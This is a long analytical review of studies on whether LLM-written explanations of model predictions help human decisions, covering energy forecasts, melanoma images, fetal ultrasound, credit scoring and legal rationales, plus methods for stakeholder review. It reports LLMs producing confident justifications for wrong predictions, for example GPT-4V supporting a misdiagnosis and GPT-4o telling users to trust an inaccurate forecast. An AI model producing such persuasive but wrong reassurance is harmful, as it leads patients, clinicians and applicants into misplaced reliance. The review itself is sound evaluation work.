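In the five energy-forecast experiments of *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen and colleagues used GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 in place of human readers. The two LLMs made 2,730 judgments on 60 weekly forecasts. Each had also written a narrative for every week, using a prompt that had done well in the researchers' earlier study of narrative quality. The table shows the share of correct answers in the first four experiments.

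| Task | Without narratives | With narratives |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Judge the size of the forecast's error | 41.7% | 39.2% |
| 2. Same task, with a placebo added | 45.0% | 47.9% |
| 3. Predict the effect of changed inputs | 53.3% | 57.9% |
| 4. Judge the error after studying examples | 36.4% | 40.5% |

None of these differences is larger than chance would explain.

In the first experiment, the LLMs chose whether the error was under 5%, 5–15%, 15–30%, or 30% or more. Among responses with a usable confidence rating, accuracy was almost the same without narratives (46.7%) and with them (46.5%). Across all responses, accuracy was slightly lower with narratives because responses without a usable rating were counted as wrong, and these were more common with narratives (38 of 240) than without (13 of 120).

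The LLMs' confidence averaged 3.33 on a scale from 1 to 5 when they had only the forecast and its input data. Adding SHAP values and the forecasting model's error statistics raised the average to 3.81. Adding the narrative raised it to 3.92, but this last increase could be due to chance. In this experiment, the SHAP values and error statistics raised confidence more than the narratives did.

The second experiment repeated the task with a placebo, a narrative written for a different week. The LLMs were right 45.8% of the time with placebos and 47.9% with real narratives. Average confidence was 3.81 without a narrative, 3.95 with a real one and 3.90 with a placebo. Lukassen and colleagues conclude that adding text raises confidence, whatever the text contains.

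The two LLMs' separate results make this less clear:

| Average confidence | No narrative | Real narrative | Placebo |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.62 | 3.90 | 3.71 |
| GPT-4o | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.09 |

Real narratives raised DeepSeek-R1's confidence three times as much as placebos did, but they did not raise GPT-4o's. Across both LLMs, the increase from placebos narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (*p* = 0.051). The placebos also contained some relevant content, because the prompt for every narrative included the same error statistics. A text about the wrong week could therefore still correctly describe how accurate the forecasting model usually is.

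In the third experiment, the researchers changed the three inputs with the largest SHAP values, for example raising or lowering consumption in an earlier week by 25%, and reran the forecasting model. The LLMs predicted whether the forecast would rise, fall or stay within 5%. The narratives may have made high confidence a better sign of a correct answer, a benefit that the average accuracy doesn't show. With them, the LLMs were right 24% of the time at a confidence of 3, 63% at 4 and 71% at 5. Without them, the figures were 41%, 56% and 56%.

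The fourth experiment tested learning by having the LLMs study five past forecasts and their outcomes, with or without narratives, and then judge the error of a new forecast that had no narrative. When the examples included narratives, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy rose from 30.9% to 40.0% and GPT-4o's fell from 41.8% to 40.9%. Confidence averaged 3.57 in both conditions. Neighbouring test weeks shared four of their five examples, so the judgments were not fully independent.

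The LLMs were poor at judging errors in every condition. In the first two experiments, 29 of the 60 forecasts had errors of 5–15%, so a reader who always gave that answer would have been right 48% of the time. No condition did better than that, although the prompt included an instruction not to default to a "safe" middle-ground answer. In the fourth experiment, no condition beat the 45% that a constant answer would have scored. Because the LLMs did no better than a constant guess, these experiments are a weak test of whether explanations help readers.

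LLMs also differ from some of the intended audience in being able to read a table of SHAP values, which they saw in these comparisons with or without the narrative. A householder who can't read the table might learn more from the narrative, or might trust it more than they should. Both LLMs are now old, and newer ones may use the information better.

### Why these results do not prove that narratives have no effect

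For the first experiment, the researchers report an odds ratio of 0.83, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.47 to 1.48. The ratio compares the odds of a correct judgment with and without a narrative, where odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. If an LLM would judge a forecast correctly 40% of the time without a narrative, its odds are 0.40/0.60, or 0.67. Multiplying those odds by each end of the interval and converting back to percentages gives an accuracy of 24% to 50% with a narrative, so the data are compatible with serious harm, no effect or a useful gain.

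To claim that an effect is practically zero, researchers can decide in advance which effects are too small to matter and check whether the data rule out larger ones. Lukassen and colleagues treated odds ratios from 0.84 to 1.20 as negligible, which means a probability of 40% would change by up to about five percentage points. They then calculated the probability that the true ratio lay in that range, given the data and some mild prior assumptions. They required a probability of 95% to claim no practical effect.

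None of their comparisons came close. The probability was 43% for the difference between real narratives and placebos, and 28% for the effect of narratives on predicting changes in the forecast. So the experiments found no reliable gain in accuracy, but they did not show that real narratives are as useless as placebos.

The first experiment was too small to reliably detect a rise of five percentage points. If every judgment concerned a separate forecast, a study would need about 1,500 judgments in each condition for an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 40% to 45%. The experiment had 120 judgments without narratives and 240 with narratives from LLMs that also had SHAP values and error statistics, all on the same 60 forecasts. Using the same forecasts in both conditions partly cancels out differences in difficulty, but not enough to make up for the small sample.

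### Corrupted inputs and a readier "reliable"

In the fifth experiment, the LLMs had to decide whether a forecast was reliable. For half of the test, Lukassen and colleagues corrupted the record of earlier consumption, making it abnormally low for cold weeks (near 51 kWh) and abnormally high for warm ones (near 328 kWh). They then reran the forecasting model, computed new SHAP values and had the LLMs write new narratives without any hint of the corruption. The correct answer was "unreliable" for corrupted inputs and "reliable" for normal ones.

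| Share of "unreliable" answers | Without narratives | With narratives |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupted inputs (correct) | 30.0% | 15.0% |
| Normal inputs (false alarm) | 5.0% | 1.7% |

With the narratives, detection halved, but false alarms also fell by two thirds. The researchers conclude that narratives reduced the LLMs' ability to flag unreliable forecasts. However, both changes could arise if the narratives made the LLMs more likely to answer "reliable" whatever the input, without making them worse at telling corrupted inputs from normal ones.

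Signal detection theory separates the two. With *H* for the share of corrupted inputs that a reader flags and *F* for the share of false alarms, the measures are

$$d' = z(H) - z(F) \qquad\qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[z(H) + z(F)\bigr]$$

The function *z* converts a proportion into a position on a normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the mean. Sensitivity, *d*′, is higher when a reader separates the two kinds of input better, and is 0 when they can't separate them at all. The criterion, *c*, is higher when a reader needs more evidence before answering "unreliable".

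| | *z*(*H*) | *z*(*F*) | *d*′ | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without narratives | −0.52 | −1.64 | 1.12 | 1.08 |
| With narratives | −1.04 | −2.13 | 1.09 | 1.58 |

Sensitivity is almost the same, while the criterion rises by half a standard deviation. The paper's main statistical test is consistent with a general shift towards answering "reliable". It found that narratives had significantly different effects on accuracy for normal and corrupted inputs, which such a shift would produce because "reliable" is right for normal inputs and wrong for corrupted ones. The odds of answering "unreliable" fell by similar proportions, to 41% of their earlier level for corrupted inputs and 32% for normal ones.

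The calculation pools two LLMs that may have behaved differently, and its false alarm rates are based on six false alarms without narratives and four with them. With three false alarms instead of six, *d*′ without narratives would have been 1.44, and the narratives would seem to have reduced sensitivity. The data fit a change of criterion well, but they can't rule out some loss of sensitivity.

The extra misses are harmful on either reading, but how much they matter depends on how common corrupted inputs are. In the experiment, half the cases had corrupted inputs, and overall accuracy fell from 62.5% without narratives to 56.7% with them. If only 5% of a company's forecasts had corrupted inputs, the same miss and false-alarm rates would give 91.8% accuracy without narratives and 94.2% with them, because there would be fewer false alarms. Accuracy would be equal if about 18% of inputs were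 corrupted. Even below that share, a company would prefer no narratives if one undetected failure cost more than many needless checks.

The remedy also depends on the cause. Readers who have become too willing to answer "reliable" might do better if the narrative did not reassure them. The prompt asked the writers to explain how much confidence the user could place in the forecast. GPT-4o ended one narrative by saying "you can reasonably trust the prediction" within a margin of 25 kWh, but the forecast was off by 33 kWh. Lukassen and colleagues suggest showing a separate warning about unusual inputs, preferably before the narrative. A simple program could have raised one here by comparing the earlier consumption with the range in the training data.

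### Clinicians who accepted more advice

Most experiments with people have been in medicine. *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (*npj Digital Medicine*, 2025) describes a trial with 63 surgeons and physicians who had experience prescribing blood products before surgery. They made decisions about short patient cases before and after receiving a computer system's advice. Each participant saw three versions of the advice, with six cases for each version, in an order that varied between participants.

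| | Result only | Result and SHAP | Result, SHAP and clinical explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usability (0 to 100) | 60.3 | 68.5 | 72.7 |
| Weight of advice, residents | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Weight of advice, faculty | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.73 |

A standard questionnaire measured usability with ten statements about the whole system, such as whether it is easy to use. Agreement with "I felt very confident using the system" rose from 2.75 to 3.49 out of 5. Ratings of unnecessary complexity hardly changed, although the third version contained the most information. The effect on acceptance varied by department. Among clinicians in surgical departments, the weight of advice rose from 0.48 to 0.58, a difference that could be due to chance.

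The trial compared acceptance, trust, satisfaction and usability. Its outcomes did not include whether the clinicians' final decisions were right for the patients, so the higher weight of advice could mean better decisions or more over-reliance. The researchers do not say in the abstract that an LLM wrote the clinical explanations, so the trial isn't evidence about LLM-written texts in particular. It does show that a familiar kind of explanation can strongly affect what clinicians do with the same result.

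Ratings of trust can also depend on presentation. *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format* (2024) compared SHAP with Occlusion-1, a simpler method that removes one feature at a time. Members of the public and medical students said they understood Occlusion-1 better and trusted it more. But when the researchers accounted for format, much of the difference seemed to come from a preference for text.

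Readers' reports about an explanation may not match how they use it. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (2024), physicians looked longer at unsafe AI recommendations than at safe ones, but they did not look appreciably more at the explanations for the unsafe ones. The physicians' reports of how useful the explanations were did not correlate with how much they looked at them.

### Right and wrong diagnoses of skin images

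A study that includes wrong predictions can separate useful reliance from over-reliance. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested explanations with 623 members of the public and 153 primary care physicians. *Nature Medicine* published the study under a new title on 4 August 2026, according to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*. The details here come from the preprint, and its main figures match those in an article about the published version, DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026).

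The members of the public looked at 12 images and decided whether each showed a melanoma (a skin cancer) or a harmless mole. An image classifier diagnosed ten of the images correctly and two incorrectly. All participants saw its diagnosis and confidence, and some groups also saw either a heat map of the important areas, three similar images or a text by GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that can process images.

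GPT-4V received the image and the classifier's diagnosis, right or wrong, and was told to explain the diagnosis. It had no information about how the classifier had reached it, so it argued for the given answer from what was visible in the image. In one case the classifier mistook an irregular mole for a melanoma, and GPT-4V supported the wrong diagnosis by pointing out that the mole's two halves had different shapes.

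The table shows how much participants' accuracy changed with the AI's help, in percentage points. Without help they were right 69.7% of the time.

| Shown with the diagnosis | AI right | AI wrong | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Text by GPT-4V | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Of the explanations, the texts produced the largest gain when the classifier was right and the largest loss when it was wrong. The extra loss compared with showing only the confidence was statistically significant. When the classifier was right, texts that three dermatologists had rated as poor helped participants more than poorly rated heat maps or similar images did, which suggests that people followed the texts without assessing their quality.

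Participants who got a text still gained the most overall, although final accuracy did not differ significantly between the four groups when compared directly. The average gain depends on how often the classifier is right, because a text adds 4.8 points over the confidence alone when the diagnosis is right and subtracts 6.5 when it is wrong. If those effects stayed the same, the advantage would disappear for a classifier that was right less than about 58% of the time, but people might follow a bad classifier less once they noticed its mistakes.

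The physicians had a harder task, because they typed in up to three possible diagnoses from a much wider range of skin diseases. Their first diagnosis was right in 11.5% of cases without AI, and AI help raised this by 21.5 percentage points on average. The increase was 25.8 points with only the classifier's confidence and 17.7 with a text by GPT-4V. The texts may have reduced the benefit or made no difference, since the 95% interval for their effect compared with confidence alone runs from 21 points worse to 4 points better.

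Wrong diagnoses had almost no effect on the physicians' accuracy, and Xu and colleagues conclude that expertise protected them. But the physicians started out right in only about one case in nine, so they could have adopted many of the wrong diagnoses without much change in their score. A count of how often they switched to the classifier's wrong answer would have been better evidence.

A comparison with 320 medical students on the same task offers some support for the researchers' view. More of the students than the physicians were "deferential", meaning right only in cases where the classifier was right. In the two-way choice between melanoma and mole, anyone who is wrong whenever the classifier is wrong must have agreed with it in those cases. But when there are hundreds of possible diseases, a student could reject the classifier's answer and still pick the wrong disease. More students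 may therefore have counted as deferential partly because they knew less than the physicians.

The texts did help physicians know when they were right. The correlation between their confidence and their accuracy was 0.49 with GPT-4V's texts and 0.08 without AI. Among the public, the texts weakened that relationship when the classifier was wrong.

Half of the participants gave their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's, and the others saw the AI's first. Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that the researchers suggest users commit to a diagnosis first. Among physicians who got text explanations, seeing the AI's diagnosis first raised the share who were deferential by 19 percentage points. But final accuracy was about the same in both orders, so the study supports this advice more as a way to keep people's judgment independent than as a way to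 improve their results.

The researchers collected the data in 2024, and GPT-4V is long out of date. A newer LLM might describe the images better, but it would have the same problem if it had to defend a wrong diagnosis, so its prompt would have to let it disagree with the diagnosis. The researchers told GPT-4V to list only criteria it was certain of and nothing else, which they acknowledge may have encouraged a confident tone.

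### Ten clinicians and the age of a fetus

Nicolson and colleagues followed individual readers more closely, asking nine sonographers and a doctor training in obstetrics to estimate fetal age from 65 ultrasound images in each of three stages, at least a day apart. In the first stage the readers saw only the images. The second stage added the model's estimate, and the third added its explanation. The explanations were heat maps and matching parts of images from the training data, with no written narrative.

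| | Image only | With estimate | With estimate and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error, days | 23.5 | 15.7 | 14.3 |
| Weight of advice | | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Appropriate reliance | | 65.8% | 69.2% |
| Confidence (1 to 5) | 3.18 | 3.33 | 3.39 |

The model's estimate clearly helped. The changes that followed the explanation could be due to chance, except for a small rise in confidence. That rise may have come from practice, because everyone did the stages in the same order.

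The effect varied widely between clinicians. Six of the ten became more accurate with the explanations, two of them by 7.1 days, and four became less accurate, two of them by more than 4 days. The 95% interval for the average effect, calculated from these ten changes, runs from 4.5 days better to 1.7 days worse. The clinicians' age, experience and earlier opinions of AI did not predict who would benefit. Those who afterwards called the explanations helpful had generally improved, whereas physicians' ratings in the eye-tracking study did not match their attention.

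Most of these clinicians would have done better to accept more of the model's advice. The model's average error was 9.4 days, so anyone who had copied every estimate would have beaten the group's average in all three stages. In the last stage, under-reliance was more than twice as common as over-reliance. In the skin study, members of the public relied too much on the classifier for the images it got wrong. A rise in the weight of advice can therefore help or harm, and telling which requires the error rates of both the model and its readers.

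### Explanations that readers can check

Some studies have found that explanations improve decisions. In the 2025 eye-tracking study *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists had an average balanced accuracy of 79.9% with the AI's predictions alone and 82.7% with explanations added. Balanced accuracy is the average of the detection rates for melanomas and for harmless lesions. The gain was statistically significant, although 20 of the dermatologists did worse with the explanations.

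*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports a larger gain among people answering questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test. The table compares participants who saw only the AI's answer with those who also saw an explanation by an LLM or an expert.

| | Answer only | Expert explanation | LLM explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI when it was right | 62.5% | 68.3% | 89.2% |
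| Recovered when the AI was wrong | 27.5% | 36.2% | 47.5% |
| Correct overall | 48.5% | 55.5% | 72.5% |

The LLM's explanations increased agreement with right answers and helped people reject wrong ones. In the skin study, the texts increased agreement with both right and wrong answers.

The kind of task may account for the difference. Everything needed to answer an LSAT question is on the page, so a reader can follow the explanation step by step and notice where the argument fails. Someone without medical training can't easily check whether an irregular edge is a sign of melanoma in a particular image. A loan officer can't tell from a narrative whether missed payments deserve 12 points, but can check whether the payments were missed. If the narrative had pointed to the entries in the applicant's file, the officer might have found the bank's letter admitting that two of the missed payments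 were its own mistake.

To test this, the bank would need to include cases where the model is wrong without telling the officers which ones. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) used such a design for questions about skin conditions. The invitations to its 46 physicians did not mention that some of the LLM's answers and citations were incorrect. Each physician answered 16 questions, which gave 736 pairs of decisions. As the title states, accuracy improved, but some of the reliance was misplaced. A bank that reported only the overall improvement would miss cases where officers wrongly relied on the model.

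## What people from the field find when they review explanations

Suppose the bank's trial shows that loan officers who read the narratives accept more of the model's wrong recommendations. The bank can't tell why from the counts, so it has to ask the officers. They may have misread a sentence, missed a figure they usually rely on, or assumed that someone had already checked the file. In a stakeholder review, people who would use the explanations or who are affected by the decisions assess the explanations in a structured way.

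### Choosing reviewers

A bank should choose reviewers by role, because people in different roles know different things. Loan officers can tell whether a narrative leaves out something they need for the decision. Applicants can tell whether a letter makes sense to someone who has never heard of a credit model, and staff who handle complaints know which sentences people misunderstand.

For *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026) interviewed 12 cardiologists, two heart failure nurses and an internist about explanations of a model's prediction of a heart failure patient's risk of sudden deterioration. To take part, they had to work regularly with such patients and routinely interpret the seven blood values the model uses. The researchers recruited them through professional networks, which may have attracted people interested in digital health, although eight of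 the 15 had never used AI at work.

Reviews can easily leave out the people affected by a decision. None of those 15 reviewers took part as a patient. For *CHiRPE*, Fong, Wang and colleagues (2026) had 28 psychiatrists, psychologists and research assistants review explanations of a young person's risk of psychosis, and they plan to include patients' views later. By contrast, for *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed people who had applied for a credit card and had no training in machine learning.

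### Ways of asking

In a think-aloud session, reviewers say what they are thinking as they read, which can reveal confusion they would have forgotten by the end. Haas and colleagues cite an earlier study that used these sessions with clinicians who were given AI advice on treating sepsis. The clinicians weighed parts of the advice against their own judgement rather than accepting or rejecting all of it.

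Interviews leave more room for follow-up questions. The interviews with the heart failure staff lasted 27 to 43 minutes and covered seven topics from a standard questionnaire, such as the level of detail and the use of the explanation in patient care. Interviewers asked what information was missing and could follow up by asking what a complete explanation would look like. Each participant saw three kinds of explanation for the same patient and ranked them at the end. The researchers varied the order of the explanations because people may judge the second by comparing it with the first.

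Rating scales are quick to complete. The questionnaire by Fong and colleagues took ten minutes and produced numbers that are easy to compare, but a rating of 2 out of 5 does not show what is wrong with the explanation. Comprehension questions have right and wrong answers, so they test whether readers understood an explanation, not just whether they feel they did.

### From comments to themes

In thematic coding, researchers label each relevant interview remark with a code and group related codes into themes. Haas and colleagues began with their seven interview topics and added codes for matters that people raised themselves, such as whether an explanation matched their own assessment of the patient. Two researchers coded eight of the interviews independently, resolved their disagreements, wrote the coding rules in a codebook and divided the other seven interviews between them.

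The study counted both the remarks and the people who made them. For example, 10 people made 17 favourable remarks about the layout of the SHAP chart. Counting only remarks could make one talkative cardiologist's views look like a consensus. No substantially new codes appeared after the thirteenth interview, which suggests that more interviews with similar staff would have added little, though patients might have raised something new.

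Cohen's kappa measures how much two coders agree beyond what chance would produce. For example, the coders could be two researchers at the bank who each read 50 comments from loan officers and mark those that ask for typical values to compare an applicant with.

| | Coder B: yes | Coder B: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder A: yes | 14 | 6 | 20 |
| Coder A: no | 6 | 24 | 30 |
| Total | 20 | 30 | 50 |

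They agree on 38 of the 50 comments, or 76%. But each coder answers "yes" 40% of the time. If they did so at random, both would say "yes" to 16% of the comments (0.4 × 0.4) and "no" to 36% (0.6 × 0.6), so they would agree on 52% by chance. With *p*ₒ for the observed agreement and *p*ₑ for the agreement expected by chance,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.76 - 0.52}{1 - 0.52} = 0.5$$

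The coders are halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

Kappa matters most for rare themes. If each coder marked only three of the 50 comments and they had one in common, they would agree on 92% of the comments, but kappa would be only 0.29. Nearly all the agreement would come from comments that obviously had nothing to do with the theme.

Krippendorff's alpha is a similar measure that also works for more than two coders. It was 0.815 for the heart failure interviews, so the two researchers applied the codes in much the same way. They could still have shared a misunderstanding, since neither had a clinical role.

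### Graphs, short texts and normal ranges

The psychosis model classifies transcripts of interviews about symptoms. Fong and colleagues presented its SHAP values in several formats, some of which they had developed with clinicians. In the narratives, a small LLM summarised what the person had said about a symptom and added a quotation. The 28 reviewers rated each format from 1 to 5 for how easy it was to interpret.

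| Format | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Chart of single words | 2.18 |
| Transcript with coloured words | 2.50 |
| Chart of symptoms | 3.71 |
| One narrative | 4.08 |
| Several narratives | 4.21 |
| Most influential sentence per symptom | 4.25 |
| Chart of symptoms and one narrative | 4.32 |

The researchers also sorted 20 written comments into eight themes. The most common were a preference for a graph and text together (six comments), requests for concise formats such as bullet points (four), and requests for structured tables of symptoms (three). The others were clearer definitions of the experiences described (two), more information about the model's inputs and outputs (two), an overview across symptoms (one), a scale of severity (one), and access to the data (one).

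The reviewers clearly preferred symptoms and sentences to isolated words. The evidence that a graph with text is the best format is much weaker. It scored 0.07 higher than the single sentences, a difference of about two rating points in total across 28 people. In the comments, the theme "graph and text" had six remarks and "concise" had four, so moving one remark from the first to the second would have tied them.

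Text may help some readers more than others. In *ContextualSHAP*, Dwiyanti, Wibisono and Nambo (2025) showed seven people charts of SHAP values from a model that predicts liver disease. The charts came without text, with a generic text written by an LLM, or with a text the LLM wrote after also being told the meaning of each feature, the purpose of the model and the type of reader. The table shows average agreement, from 1 to 5, with statements such as "The explanation was clear and easy to comprehend".

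| | Chart only | Generic text | Text with context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five lay readers | 1.55 | 2.64 | 3.28 |
| Two doctors | 3.25 | 3.90 | 4.20 |

The added context raised lay readers' ratings by an average of 0.64 points and the doctors' by 0.3. The doctors said they could interpret the charts without much help and preferred short texts. But their gain comes from three ratings that each rose by one point, so another pair of doctors could easily have given a different result. The lay readers' confidence that they had understood the model's reasoning rose from 1.6 to 3.8, the largest increase on any statement. The study had no comprehension questions to check whether that confidence was justified.

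Twelve of the 15 heart failure staff also preferred a chart, ranking the SHAP chart ahead of a table of counterfactual scenarios and a short rule based on two blood values. The staff also wanted something to compare the patient's values with. One nurse said, "It would be complete for me if normal ranges were included." A cardiologist cared more about the trend, because a steep rise can matter more than a single value. Applicants need a comparison too, because "85% card utilisation" means little to someone who doesn't know what is typical.

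The counterfactual table listed three alternative sets of blood values that would lower the predicted risk. Six people mistook these for measurements of the patient over time. One cardiologist also warned that a scenario with higher haemoglobin might prompt someone to give a blood transfusion, which would be the wrong treatment. Rerunning the model would not have exposed this problem, because the predicted risk does fall when haemoglobin rises.

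### Conclusions that the explanation does not support

An applicant can find a letter perfectly clear and still draw a false conclusion from it. The nine people whom Xuan and colleagues interviewed saw explanations of a model that scores requests for a higher credit card limit. One explanation was a chart of SHAP values for an applicant called Alex. They had to answer four questions using only the chart:

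- Which three features had the biggest impact on Alex's score?
- Did the current value of a given feature help or hurt the score?
- Would the score go up or down if that feature increased?
- What could Alex change to get a score of 50?

The chart has the information to answer only the first two questions, and all nine people read it correctly for those. Four of them also used it to answer the third. One reasoned that features with negative contributions must have low values, so Alex needed to increase them. An applicant at the fictitious bank could make a similar mistake. After reading that nine years in one job lowered the risk by 4 points, they could conclude that a tenth year would lower it further, when the model might treat everything over five years the same.

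More information did not reliably correct these mistakes. The interviewees next saw three kinds of explanation side by side, which together contained all the answers. Many stuck with the one they found most intuitive and either took the others as confirmation or ignored them.

The researchers then tested 316 people online, half of them with SHAP charts. Each person answered ten questions about two new applicants. Every question included the option "cannot tell from this explanation", which was the correct answer to six of the ten. Before the test, one group saw example charts with a brief note. A second group could also question a chatbot that pointed out when a chart could not answer their question. For the third group, the chatbot then also showed a different explanation that could answer it. Nobody could use the chatbot during the test.

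| Preparation with SHAP charts | Correct on answerable questions | Correct on unanswerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| Chart and note | 67.6% | 28.7% |
| Chatbot that points out limits | 79.2% | 49.7% |
| Chatbot that also shows another explanation | 80.4% | 65.7% |

Without the chatbot, people gave an unsupported answer to 71% of the unanswerable questions. Scores on the answerable questions rose with the chatbot, so it did more than teach people to choose "cannot tell", a habit that would have lowered those scores. Part of the improvement could come from practice, since the groups with a chatbot spent five to six minutes longer on the study.

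Agreement with "this explanation is easy to understand" did not differ significantly between the groups, so ratings would not have revealed either the problem or the improvement.

These explanations were charts, but a bank could test its narratives in the same way:

| Question about the loan narrative | Correct answer |
|---|---|
| Which factor raised the predicted risk the most? | The missed payments |
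| Did nine years in one job raise or lower it? | Lowered it |
| Would the risk be below 30% with one missed payment fewer? | Cannot tell |
| Do missed payments matter most for every applicant? | Cannot tell |

If many applicants got the third question wrong, the bank could add a sentence explaining that the figures do not predict how the score would change, then run the test again.

### Who notices factual errors

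People with different backgrounds can also disagree on whether an explanation is correct. *Evaluating the Reliability of Large Language Model-Generated Explanations in Dialogue-Based XAI* (Feustel, Rach and colleagues, 2025) compares two sets of answers to questions that users had asked a chatbot about loan and diabetes predictions. The chatbot's original answers came from fixed templates, and the new ones came from an OpenAI model (the paper names both GPT-4o and GPT-4.1). Nine AI specialists and 11 lay people rated the answers from 1 to 5.

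| | Template | LLM |
|---|---|---|
| Factual correctness, specialists | 4.54 | 3.82 |
| Factual correctness, lay raters | 3.59 | 3.79 |
| Usefulness, specialists | 2.94 | 4.19 |
| Usefulness, lay raters | 2.49 | 3.94 |

The specialists rated the LLM's answers as less factual than the templates. Lay raters rated them as slightly more factual, but that difference could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.42), so the safer conclusion is that they missed a problem the specialists noticed. Both groups found the LLM's answers much more useful.

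The gap was widest for answers about SHAP values, where the specialists rated the template answers 4.55 and the LLM's 2.35. The researchers had flipped the direction of the bars to make the charts easier for lay users. They told the LLM about this, but it sometimes read the bars in the usual direction and got the effects wrong. Lay raters also scored the LLM's answers lower, at 3.29 compared with 3.91, but still tended to prefer them.

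The raters hardly agreed on which answers were correct. Krippendorff's alpha for factual correctness was 0.02 among the specialists and 0.04 among the lay raters, even though the researchers calculated it from the three most consistent raters in each group. The significance tests also treat about 125 ratings as independent, although they came from only nine specialists. The specialists' expertise was in AI rather than in lending or diabetes.

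### A lawyer reads the model's reasons

*Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (Namazov, Koref and Habernal, 2026) compares evaluations of the same explanations by computed metrics, a legal expert and LLM judges. The classifier being explained predicts whether the European Court of Human Rights will find a violation in a case. Two methods, MaRC and ISR, explain each prediction by picking out fragments of the case text, without using an LLM to turn them into a narrative.

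Four legal experts first had to work out what a reviewer should assess. They labelled three cases independently, discussed their disagreements and revised the guidelines, then repeated the process in three more rounds of four, two and three cases. In a trial run, they judged that 308 of 329 fragments did not support a violation. They decided that a single fragment conveys too little on its own and that a reviewer should judge all the fragments from a case together.

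In the main study, one expert picked out the passages in ten cases that seemed to support a violation. For each case, a second expert then read one set of extracts from each method and one from the first expert, 30 sets in all. The second expert decided whether each set supported a violation and whether it was enough to conclude that one had occurred. The researchers scaled both metrics in the table so that higher is better.

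| | MaRC | ISR | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | 0.61 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| Comprehensiveness | 0.78 | 0.62 | 0.45 |
| Cases that failed both of the expert's criteria | 7 of 10 | 9 of 10 | |

MaRC did better on both metrics than any other method in the study, but it failed both of the expert's criteria in seven cases. Many of the fragments were unreadable, such as "stated that, based" or pieces of dates. The first expert had chosen whole paragraphs or long passages, which kept the order of events clear.

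MaRC scores highly on the metrics partly because it searches for fragments that are sufficient and comprehensive for the classifier. The expert's verdict could mean that MaRC failed to find the classifier's reasons, or that the classifier really relies on dates and broken phrases, in which case the fragments are faithful and the problem lies in the classifier. A reviewer who sees only the fragments can't tell which. If an LLM had rewritten the fragments as fluent sentences, the reviewer might not have noticed anything wrong.

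Three open LLMs from 2024 or earlier judged the same 30 sets. Llama 3.1 agreed best with the expert, on sufficiency, with a kappa of 0.40, which Namazov and colleagues call fair. The 95% interval runs from 0.05 to 0.71, so the true agreement could be anywhere from close to chance to quite good. Showing Llama examples of the expert's judgments did not improve this agreement.

These verdicts come from one lawyer reviewing ten cases, despite the plural in the title. Another lawyer might have been more lenient. In the trial, the experts' agreement on single fragments, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.73 for MaRC and 0.53 for ISR. The researchers say they limited the number of cases because the expert work cost thousands of euros.

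### Familiar reasons and polite answers

Ten of the 15 heart failure staff said that the SHAP chart matched their clinical view. One cardiologist said, "That matches what I would have guessed at first glance." This is useful evidence that the model's reasons are medically sensible, but the staff could not check whether the chart was faithful to the model. A loan officer would probably accept the swapped SHAP values from the loan example as readily as the correct ones. Reviewers may also reject an unfamiliar reason that the model really used. The staff did not always like familiar explanations, though. Ten of them complained that the short rule was too simple or contained nothing new.

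Haas and colleagues also asked what each explanation revealed about the reliability of the prediction. Nine people answered favourably about the SHAP chart. But SHAP values don't show how often a model is right, so these reviewers may have drawn the kind of unsupported conclusion seen in the credit card study.

Politeness can also distort a review. One of the two interviewers had helped to develop the prototype, and some staff may have softened their criticism if they knew this. It isn't clear from the study how much difference this made. An interviewer with no stake in the system or an anonymous questionnaire, like the one for the psychosis model, would reduce the risk. A bank could also include a narrative that reverses the sign of one feature's effect. Reviewers who praise it as warmly as the others are either being polite or haven't checked it against the table.

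### Eleven of twelve cardiologists

*Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection* (Khalid, Hussain and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that classifies heartbeats from wearable sensors and uses an LLM to turn the SHAP values into a short report for a doctor. Twelve practising cardiologists read reports on normal and abnormal beats and rated five statements. Eleven agreed the reports increase trust in the prediction, nine said they would be comfortable using the system as a diagnostic aid, and seven thought it provided new clinical insights.

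The 95% confidence interval for 11 out of 12 is 61.5% to 99.8%. It accounts for chance in which cardiologists took part, treating them as a random sample, but not for politeness or people's tendency to agree with statements put to them.

Khalid and colleagues also do not describe a comparison with any other kind of report. A text written from shuffled SHAP values, or a plain statement of the classifier's confidence, might have increased trust just as much.

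The figure also doesn't show whether the extra trust was deserved. On the main test data, the classifier missed about one in 13 abnormal beats. For each missed beat, the LLM would write a report explaining why the beat was normal. The researchers don't mention any reports in the survey that explained a wrong prediction. They acknowledge that the survey measured perceptions and that measuring the effect on diagnoses would take a controlled trial.

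Here is an invented example of two kinds of report, with cardiologists' average trust on a scale from 1 to 5:

| | No report | Report A | Report B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions | 3.4 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| Wrong predictions | 3.4 | 4.2 | 2.3 |

Report A raises trust in every prediction, including the wrong ones, while Report B helps cardiologists tell correct predictions from wrong ones. In a survey that included only correct predictions, 11 of 12 cardiologists could say that either report increased their trust.

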